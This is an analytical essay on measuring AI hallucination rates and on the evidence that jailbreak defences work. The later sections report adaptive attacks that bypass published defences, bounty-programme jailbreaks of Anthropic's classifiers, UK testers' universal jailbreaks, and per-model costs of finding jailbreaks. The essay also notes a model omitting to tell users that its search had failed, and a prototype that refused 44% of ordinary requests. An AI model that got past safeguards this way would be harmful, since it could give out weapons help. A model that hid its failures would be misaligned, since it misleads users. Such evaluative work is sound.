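| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| A model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini ranks slightly ahead on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order. These scores apply the penalty after the models had answered, and a model that knew about it beforehand might have abstained more often. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold.

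A model that always abstains beats both of the others at t = 0.5 and at t = 0.75. This ranking is reasonable for a user who would rather have no answer than one that is less than 75% likely to be right, because neither of the other models' answers were worth having as a whole. But a model that always abstains is useless, and it would still pass any test that only required zero hallucinations. A claim to have solved hallucination therefore needs two numbers: the share of answers that are wrong and the share of answerable questions that the model answers.

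### Proofs that no model can escape

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a broader conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, using the theory of what computers can calculate. They assume every possible question has exactly one correct output and count any other output as a hallucination.

The proof uses diagonalisation, which can be pictured as a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. The list of models is endless and includes every current language model at every stage of its training. The diagonal of the table holds the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. The proof defines the correct answer to each question as something different from the answer on the diagonal, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers that all earlier models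 in the list give to it, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

The proof shows that no model can match every possible set of correct answers. It doesn't show that a given model must be wrong about any particular question in history or medicine, because the proof defines its correct answers specifically to contradict the models. Xu and colleagues also name some real tasks that would take current models too long, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, which for n = 50 means more than a quadrillion strings. By their definition, a model that fails to complete the list has hallucinated, though most users would call the answer incomplete.

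The paper's main theorem doesn't cover a model that gets information from outside its training examples, for instance from a search engine or a calculator. According to the paper, a model can also avoid hallucinating by never answering.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and prove a slightly stronger version of it, but also prove that the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as anyone likes. The two results are compatible because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users ask those questions only about one time in a million.

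The proof by Suzuki and colleagues needs an enormous number of training examples with correct answers, drawn from the same mix of questions that users will ask. Its "model" is a program that memorises every example and returns a blank for any question it hasn't seen, which they don't recommend for practical use. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 206 trillion possible strings of ten characters. They show that without some assumption about how language works, any other method would also need data on this exponential scale. They conclude that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the training method, not a limit on what computers can do.

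That conclusion is a fair reply to the diagonal argument, which sets no minimum on how often a model fails, but the conclusion gives developers no reason to expect a low hallucination rate from a realistic amount of data. Under the proof's definition, a blank also counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be an acceptable answer. If blanks counted as abstentions, the program would never hallucinate, however little data it had, because it only repeats correct answers, but it would leave most questions unanswered.

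Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, examines how much of the computability argument still holds when a system may abstain. In a formal theory of arithmetic, some statements are provable, some are refutable and some are neither. Imamura shows that any program that always responds with yes, no or an abstention, and is never wrong, must abstain on some statements that the theory can prove or refute. A program could search through all possible proofs for one that settles a statement, but if the statement is neither provable nor refutable, the search would go on forever, and the program has no general way of knowing when to stop and abstain.

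The obstacle disappears in simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition only. Imamura's theorem is also about the worst case, so we can't infer from it how many ordinary questions a chatbot would have to decline.

### What abstention costs in practice

Experiments give some idea of how often models refuse answerable questions when they abstain to avoid hallucinating, though mostly with small or older models. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested three GPT models on 50 questions, only ten of which had a clear answer in the material supplied. Without instructions to abstain, GPT-4o answered 30% of the 50 questions when it should have abstained. When Hintsanen told it to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, that rate fell to zero, but the model also refused one of the ten answerable questions. Zero failures in 50 trials is still compatible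 with a true rate of almost 6%.

Hintsanen also tried a filter that blocked an answer if the model's replies varied too much between attempts or had too little in common with the supplied text. The filter blocked no answers to the answerable questions. But when two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o tended to pick the same one each time, and the filter let through seven out of ten such answers. Combining the instruction with the filter brought GPT-4o's hallucinations back to zero, and the model again refused one of the ten answerable questions.

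Training a model to abstain can make it abstain too often or too rarely. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems. The reward was much like the scoring rule, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right on about 70% of the problems it answered. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining would earn the same average reward if the penalty were about 2.34.

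With a quarter of that penalty, the trained model abstained on only 1% to 3% of new problems. With four times that penalty, which corresponds to t of about 0.9, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had previously solved in all eight tries. With a penalty of about 2.9, close to the one for t = 0.75, it answered 94%. By then its accuracy had improved enough to make answering worthwhile overall. It was only slightly selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had solved in five or fewer of the eight earlier tries and on 1% of the rest.

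Under the scoring rule, the best response depends on the question, but training in this experiment mostly changed how readily the model answered at all. Each penalty had only one or two training runs, and a larger model might behave differently. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder trade-off from rewarding "I don't know" directly. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

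Developers can also leave the model unchanged and train a second component to select which of its answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, using thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Training the model itself by reinforcement learning produced no consistent gains. They trained the second component, which they call a selector, on 8,000 of the model's answers to predict which ones were likely to be right.

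With the selector, the system answered 30.9% of a set of trivia questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. With a simpler filter based on the model's own confidence, it answered 20.2%, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector's main benefit was therefore more right answers, roughly 26 per 100 questions instead of 16, while wrong answers stayed between four and five. The system still declined more than two-thirds of the questions. The grading was strict, and some answers marked wrong may have been correct but written in a form missing from the answer key.

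Terven and colleagues then applied the selector, without adjusting it, to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. It did better than the simpler filter, but its average score was below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. Testing only on the trivia questions would not have revealed this.

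## Why does a model hallucinate rarely in one use and often in another?

In spring 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a hallucination rate of about 10% on one well-known test and 50% on another. Both figures can be right, because the tests use different tasks and divide the errors by different totals. A developer's claim of a low hallucination rate therefore applies to a particular task and way of counting.

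### Reading a text and recalling a fact

The lower figure comes from a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that also develops software for detecting hallucinations. Each model summarises a set of articles, and an automatic grader checks each summary for claims the article doesn't support. *The Hallucination Showdown* (Intelligibberish, 2026) lists March 2026 results of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model can do well on this test without prior knowledge of the subject, because the article contains the facts.

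The higher figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which tests how well models recall facts about economically important subjects. In a May 2026 table on the software site CodingFleet, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a hallucination rate of 50% on this test and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 86%. Artificial Analysis calculates the rate only from the questions a model didn't get right, as the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining, so 86% is not the share of all questions that GPT-5.5 got wrong.

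Suppose a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. It is wrong on 20% of all the questions, which is how OpenAI reported its SimpleQA results. It is wrong on 25% of the questions it answered, which is the rate HalluLens uses. Artificial Analysis would report a hallucination rate of 50%, because it divides the wrong answers by the 40 questions the model didn't answer correctly.

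Which model ranks first also depends on the measure. In late 2026, a different model led each of the three AA-Omniscience rankings. Claude Fable 5.1 recalled the most, answering 68% of the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It scored 54 to Fable 5.1's 46. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22% of the questions and Gemini 4 Carbon on at most about 14%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate.

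Models' rankings can also reverse between tasks. Bang and colleagues gave the same 2024 models short questions, longer writing tasks and questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented animal species. Llama-3.1-405B gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o on the short questions. In longer answers, about 43% of the Llama model's claims lacked support in the reference text, compared with 29% of GPT-4o's. One possible reason is that the Llama model refused more than half of the short questions but only 9% of the longer ones, so it no longer avoided the subjects it had learned least about. It did better than GPT-4o again on the invented things, answering as if they were real 7% of the time, compared with 42% for GPT-4o.

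### Hard documents and ordinary-looking requests

Vectara's leaderboard used to show much lower hallucination rates. In August 2025 the best models had rates of 0.6% to 1.1%, according to a copy of its project page on Ecosyste.ms. One of them, Kimi K2, had a rate of 1.1% but summarised only 89.5% of the articles, and a model that skips difficult articles may look more reliable than it is.

Vectara then introduced a harder set of articles, meant to challenge even the most advanced models, and two newer flagship models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had hallucination rates of around 10% on it. The harder articles are the most obvious explanation, since models are unlikely to have become ten times worse in a few months. Changes in grading can also affect the rates, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes Vectara's work on a more accurate grader,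 which uses examples of hallucinations that people have labelled. In summer 2025, a developer could truthfully have advertised a rate below 1% for summaries, but whether a customer would have seen a similar rate depended on how closely the customer's documents resembled the easier set.

A request can be harder than it looks. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 270 impossible programming requests. Some asked for code using a software package that doesn't exist, and others for an algorithm that mathematicians have proved impossible. The models hallucinated on 54% of these requests and refused 31%. They could have refused more without becoming useless, because they wrongly refused in only one of 1,547 responses to similar requests that were possible.

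Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in hallucination, while differences between models explained only 15%. The models caught the mistake 86% of the time when a request misspelled the name of a real package, but they wrote code 94% of the time when it gave a plausible name for a package that had never existed. Presenting a task as routine work instead of asking a question raised the hallucination rate by 21 percentage points. A tester who writes requests as exam questions could therefore measure a much lower rate than a programmer would see in routine work.

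Model size helped more with some of these requests than with others. When the task was impossible in theory, the hallucination rate fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest. For packages and features that didn't exist, it fell only from 88% to 61%. A model can work out that a task contradicts itself, but not whether someone has published a package with a particular name. Kalai and colleagues described the same difficulty with birthdays.

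### Errors per claim and errors per answer

A long answer contains many claims, so a tester can measure either the share of claims that are false or the share of answers that contain a false claim. According to AIgazine, a technology site, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave both figures for prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. About 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

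If errors were independent, those two figures would fit an answer with about seven claims, since 1 − 0.992<sup>7</sup> is 5.5%. At the same error rate, a research summary with 50 claims would have a 33% chance of containing a mistake. In practice, errors probably cluster in answers on difficult subjects, so the chance for a typical summary may be lower. Someone who plans to forward the whole summary to a client needs to know how often answers of that length contain a mistake.

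Counting hallucinations per answer can be unfair to models that write more. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,170 questions about images. One of its measures marks each answer as a hallucination or not, while others split the answer into claims and check each one. Google's Gemini models looked worse than OpenAI's GPT models on the first measure because their longer answers gave them more chances to make a mistake. On the claim-by-claim measures, Gemini was not substantially more prone to inventing things.

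The same paper shows how much one model's hallucination rate can vary with the type of question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, hallucinated on 9.5% of questions about whether something was present in an image and on 88% of questions it should have refused. An overall average therefore depends heavily on how many questions of each type the testers include.

### Web search and the voting test

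Web search should help with facts that a model never learned, because the model can read them instead of recalling them. But it also adds new ways to fail, since the search may return nothing useful, an old page, or a page about another place. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) recounts an earlier test of search products with 200 queries. ChatGPT Search answered all of them and was completely wrong on 57%. Perplexity, which did best, was wrong on 37%.

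Voting rules are hard for such products to get right. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines, postal ballot procedures and polling places differ between US states and counties and change with every election. A model may find an official page and still give a voter the deadline from two years ago.

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports interim results from 151,872 answers about 63 close races. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions verbatim as prompts, so most were the kind of question voters were already asking. The products cited about ten sources per answer on average.

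In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained a factual statement that was wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. The nonprofit's announcement doesn't give the number of answers behind each figure, so readers can't calculate the margins of error. But a gap as large as that between Claude and ChatGPT is unlikely to be chance unless the sample was small.

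Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, and that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the public website. If so, the choice of interface doesn't explain Claude's poor result. Anthropic's general point is still sound, because a model with different instructions and tools is in effect a different product. A voter needs the figure for the public website, while a company building a voting app needs the figure for the developer interface with its own settings.

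Two other 2026 studies found higher rates for election questions, but they counted different things. Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) covers one of them. In the other, the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that study's findings on elections.

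| Reported by | Questions | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner | How to vote | Wrong or outdated on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Gardner | How to vote | Could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline | 5.9% |
| Gardner | All election questions | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Nix | How to vote | Incomplete or outdated | Nearly a third |
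| Bloomberg Government | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Bloomberg Government | Elections | Failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

A company could quote the 5.1% and a critic could quote the 90%, and both figures would come from real studies of chatbots and the same elections. The table can't show whether the products improved between May and October, because the questions, products and definitions all changed.

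### What companies have promised and reported

Legal research companies were among the first to sell AI products as free of hallucinations. LexisNexis, for example, advertised hallucination-free linked legal citations. These companies' products search a database of cases and statutes and give the model the relevant text. In 2024, researchers at Stanford tested such products with just over 200 legal questions, including some that rested on a false premise. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that didn't support what it said. LexisNexis's product hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Thomson Reuters's Westlaw product on about 33%, and GPT-4, working without a legal database, on 43%.

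LexisNexis replied that it had promised reliable citations, not perfect answers. A citation can link to a real case that doesn't support the answer, so the company could have kept that promise even though one answer in six was wrong. But a lawyer who read "hallucination-free" in an advertisement could easily have missed the distinction. Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study hadn't tested its main research tool. The researchers then got access to that tool and measured the 33% rate. The company said its own tests, based on how customers used the tool, showed about 90% accuracy. The Stanford questions were deliberately difficult, so the rate in everyday legal work may well have been lower than 33%, but even the company's figure implies that about one answer in ten was inaccurate.

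Forecasts have been just as vague. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025, but he didn't name a task or a rate. For the ordinary use of chatbots, the prediction was wrong. GPT-5.2 still made a major error in about one response in 17, and the election studies found frequent errors in 2026. A defender could point to Vectara's easier articles, on which several models had hallucination rates below 1% in August 2025.

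OpenAI has been more careful in its recent system cards. *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models OpenAI put into ChatGPT that August, uses three sets of difficult prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and medical, legal and financial questions. Another AI model with web access grades each claim and each response as a whole. The larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on all three sets. OpenAI warns in the card that these rates don't reflect how often errors occur in actual use.

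OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results on conversations that users had flagged. It measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the error the user reported. The second measure tests what the first section called a repair claim, and a model could pass it while making a new mistake in the same answer. The card says Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and gives the same warning about production rates. Neither card says that hallucination is solved or gives a rate for ordinary use.

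Even a carefully worded result can be hard to check. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed Astra's published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% on the day it launched, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. Astra had about 66% fewer hallucinations than Sol by the original rates, and about 79% fewer by the revised ones. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that the system card gave barely any details of this test and omitted the number of questions. Readers can't tell how precise the 2% figure is or why it was revised.

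hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026. One test asks in 12 languages about facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model was wrong on 12.1% of the questions, right on about 33%, and responded that it was unsure on 55.2%. Its error rate was low largely because it abstained so often. It was wrong on 12.1 of every 44.8 questions it answered, which works out to 27%.

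### What a claim about one use must state

A developer can make a credible claim about hallucination by limiting it to one use, but a claim like "reliable for legal research" is too vague for someone else to test. The developer needs to state the task, the users, the tools, how the output is checked and the period covered, as well as the failure rate and how they counted failures.

How often a model hallucinates depends on the task, including the material and its difficulty. On Vectara's easier articles, some of Google's Gemini models had hallucination rates below 1%, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of about 10% on the harder ones. It also depends on the users, because people phrase requests differently and use different languages. In Gardner's results, 32% of Spanish-language voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions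 in English, so a claim based on English questions doesn't cover Spanish speakers.

The tools include web search, databases and the developer's own instructions to the model. For the midterms, OpenAI planned to supply ChatGPT with information from the nonprofit Democracy Works on registration, deadlines and polling places, according to the newsletter Anchor Change. That could support a strong claim about voting logistics in the United States, but it would not support one about candidates' policies or elections in other countries.

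Checking is whatever happens between the model giving an answer and someone relying on it. Dasu and colleagues recommend looking up package names in the public registries where programmers publish packages, whatever the size of the model. An ordinary program can do this and reject any name that isn't there. It can't tell whether an existing package is the right one, or whether the rest of the code is sound. If a person does the checking, whoever makes the claim should say what that person does. A lawyer who only confirms that a cited case exists will not catch an answer that misstates the court's decision.

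A claim that a model rarely hallucinates in a given use has to state the period it covers, because both the model and the facts can change. A developer may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and the newer model may be worse at some tasks. An answer about where to vote that was right in the spring can be wrong by October because the county has moved a polling place.

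For a voting assistant, a complete claim might read: "In October 2026, we tested the public version of our assistant with its official data feed on. We used 3,000 randomly chosen questions about registration deadlines that users in Arizona had asked in English or Spanish. The assistant gave no wrong dates and declined to answer 4% of the questions. Every answer links to the state's own page." By the rule of three, the developer could then claim an error rate below 0.1% for that use, if the questions were independent and the grading was sound. This claim is modest, but an outside tester could try to disprove it.

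### Users who leave the stated use

One objection is that people don't stay within the limits a developer sets. About four in ten US adults say they use chatbots to search for information, according to States United, and Anchor Change reports that 43% of actual or likely users would check claims with one. Someone who uploads a lease and asks for a summary may next ask whether one of its clauses is legal in her city. The summary is based on a text the model has been given, while the answer about the clause may depend on what the model learned about local law in training. She can't tell from the screen that the error rate may have changed.

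A small amount of this drift can account for most of the errors. Suppose a product is wrong on 1% of questions within its stated use and on 30% of questions outside it. If one question in ten falls outside, the overall error rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

More than three-quarters of those errors come from questions that the developer's claim excludes. The claim would be accurate but would still give users a poor idea of how much to trust the product.

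The objection is weaker against a product that can enforce its limits. A lease-reading tool could answer only when it can point to a passage in the lease, and otherwise tell the user that the lease doesn't cover the question. It would sometimes misjudge which questions the lease covers, so the developer would have to measure those mistakes too. The registry check for software packages also works no matter how a programmer phrases a request.

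A general chatbot has no such boundary, because its developer invites people to ask about almost anything. The developer could test a random sample of what people actually ask, which would include the drift, and report separate hallucination rates for the main kinds of question. The prompts used for GPT-5.2 show that tests modelled on real conversations are feasible, although an automatic grader will miss some errors. Until a developer publishes such figures, a low rate on summaries is a reason to trust the chatbot's summaries but gives little reason to trust its other answers.

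A product can also end up operating outside its stated use without the user doing anything unusual. If a chatbot's search tool stops working, the model has only its memory to draw on for questions it would have answered by reading current pages. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra under this condition by giving it tasks that normally need a search and making the tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as Astra did. A user who doesn't know that the search failed may mistake an answer from memory for a current one instead of checking elsewhere.

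## What evidence shows that a defence against jailbreaks works?

Attackers change their prompts when a defence stops them, so a tester can't measure the defence's strength by sampling ordinary requests, as they could to measure how often a model hallucinates. A developer's claim that a safeguard blocks 99% of attacks is often based on a list of previously published attacks. Better evidence comes from skilled people who know how the defence works, try hard to break it and record how much effort they needed.

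### Why a fixed list of attacks proves little

A filter that blocked only the exact prompts on a list would have an attack success rate of zero on that list, yet anyone who changed a word would get through. Real filters do better than this on new prompts, but a score on the list doesn't measure how much better, and an attacker who has studied the defence will write new prompts.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence. The defences included protective instructions added to the model's prompt, training on examples of attacks, separate filters, and checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded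 more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defences that add instructions to counter prompt injection, let as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard test succeed, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, which uses training to counter prompt injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Against the two jailbreak defences tested, RPO and Circuit Breakers, adaptive attacks succeeded 98% and 100% of the time. PIGuard, a filter, held up best, but 71% of the attacks on it still succeeded. Secrecy helped only a little. Attacks on MELON, which uses a hidden check, succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% when the attacker did.

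The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On some of the defences and tasks, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A developer who has tested a safeguard only with automated attacks may therefore overestimate how well it works.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that no test of this kind can prove a defence robust. A tester can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail, so the strength of the evidence depends on how hard the tester tried. They gave the attackers ample computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken, so their results don't measure how difficult it was to break. A filter that a determined expert can beat may still stop most casual attempts, and the researchers describe filters as a useful but limited part of a larger defence.

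### Measuring the effort an attacker needs

Even if experts can usually find a way past a defence, a developer can try to make the search take a lot of time and effort. Testers mostly measure the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that universal jailbreaks matter because a person without scientific training who wants to make such a weapon needs detailed help with many steps. This person also can't tell which answers are wrong. In a simplified version of their calculation, the person has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each of ten independent steps, so the chance of getting all ten is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the person would probably get most or all of them.

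The argument is weaker if the attacker can get the missing steps from another model or from a book. Narrower jailbreaks can matter too. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), an alleged narrow jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

Testers report the effort needed for a jailbreak in hours, in money or by the expertise of the people who succeeded. Hours are easy to record, but a specialist who knows the system gets more done in an hour than a hobbyist. Some testers give the time one successful attacker needed, while others add up the time of everyone who tried, which can be dozens of times longer. Money makes it easier to compare models, but the amount depends on the price of computing and on the tools the attacker already has. Expertise may matter most,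 but it is the hardest to express as a number.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to generate harmless and harmful conversations from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, then trained safety classifiers on those conversations. They then offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No one found a universal jailbreak, which had to produce answers to all ten questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

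The safeguard let some harmful information through, although no report contained a universal jailbreak. Nine of the 113 reports had answers to more than six of the questions at half the usual detail. When the researchers required full detail, no report had answers to more than five. Many of the best reports had exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading instead of beating the classifiers, so some of these answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest.

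This prototype was also too restrictive to use as a product, because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. The team then built a lighter version to block information about chemical weapons. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

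The system that withstood 3,000 hours of attacks by participants was a prototype, and the low rate of refusing ordinary requests was measured on a later version, so the two results can't be combined to describe one system. The later version's resistance to attack was tested with prompts generated in advance. These included new kinds of attack, which makes them a better test than a list of old ones, but nobody had spent weeks adapting them to that version.

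In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to try to get detailed answers from it to eight questions about chemical weapons. An update to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the research, reports that the 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline. The other two used methods that didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. If the aim is to keep dangerous answers from getting out, all four attacks succeeded, including the three that Anthropic didn't count as clear universal jailbreaks.

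The challenge was easier than a real attack in one respect, because participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. A criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out.

The earlier test found no universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours, but it was too short to rule out the rate seen in the later test, which was one in 3,700 hours. If people find universal jailbreaks at random at that average rate, 3,000 hours of testing will produce none about 44% of the time. The comparison is rough because the systems and participants differed, and people learn as they go.

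### The 2026 successor

A later Anthropic team found that the first design was weaker than the bounty programme had suggested. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that design and had new participants attack both it and three improved designs. The test used eight questions. A jailbreak counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

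| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks among them | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a cheap classifier first | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system, which also uses the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

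The participants who found the four universal jailbreaks in the first design needed 27 hours on average. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The final system refused one ordinary request in 2,000. It also cost far less to run, and a developer is more likely to leave a cheap safeguard switched on for everyone.

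The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is based on a single discovery in 198,000 attempts. A system only as strong as the two-stage design would have about a 48% chance of yielding at most one discovery in that many attempts, and one only as strong as the first design would have about a 12% chance. These estimates assume that discoveries happen at random and that the participants were equally skilled. The figures suggest an improvement over the first design, but they can't show that the final system is harder to break than the two-stage one.

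The bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The final system's clean result comes from the same kind of programme, so it is good evidence that the system withstands the participants but weaker evidence that it withstands the best attackers.

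### What the UK's testers found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for developers before and after release. By December 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. But the effort required differed greatly between two models released six months apart. For the earlier model, an expert needed about ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked help with biological misuse. For the later one, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak.

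This improvement is real, but it was measured on only two models, in one of the most heavily defended domains. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of the institute's red team, reports that finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Safeguards on open-weight models were also much easier to defeat. Anyone who has downloaded such a model can switch off its filters, and the developer can't repair the copy. A developer who says that jailbreaks have become 40 times harder should therefore name the model and the kind of request.

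A customer can't assume that a more capable version of a model is also better defended. In data from a public competition, the institute found almost no relationship between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack, with the score accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to the work that developers put into building and testing them.

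The institute's hours are hard to compare with those from Anthropic's programmes. One expert needed seven hours, while the 1,736 hours are the total for everyone who attacked the final classifier system. The closest equivalent in that programme is the 30 hours spent finding its one high-risk vulnerability. Government testers may also know more about the system they are attacking. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving them prototypes of safeguards and unprotected versions of the model. An outside attacker would probably need longer, though nobody has measured how much longer.

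More recent results give no sign that finding jailbreaks has become impractical for experts. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story published by The Star in May, reported that the institute's red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. Because these tests covered hacking rather than biology, the drop from the earlier seven hours to six doesn't mean that safeguards got worse.

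The same thing happened with GPT-5.6. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, from the security company Penligent, summarises OpenAI's system card disclosures. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and blocked them before release, which is evidence that the defence works against those attacks. But every round had produced another jailbreak, which is a reason to expect that a further round would have too.

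### What a price of $58 or $14,000 means

Most developers compare a new model's safeguards with those of their own previous model, which makes it hard to tell which company's safeguards are stronger. In June and July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on models from four developers (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks, tried each candidate on a few harmful requests, and dropped any that failed on more than half. They tested the rest on more requests and finally on a full set of 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and computer attacks. They counted a candidate as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in one domain.

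| Model | Universal among 1,000 random candidates | Universal among 500 candidates chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

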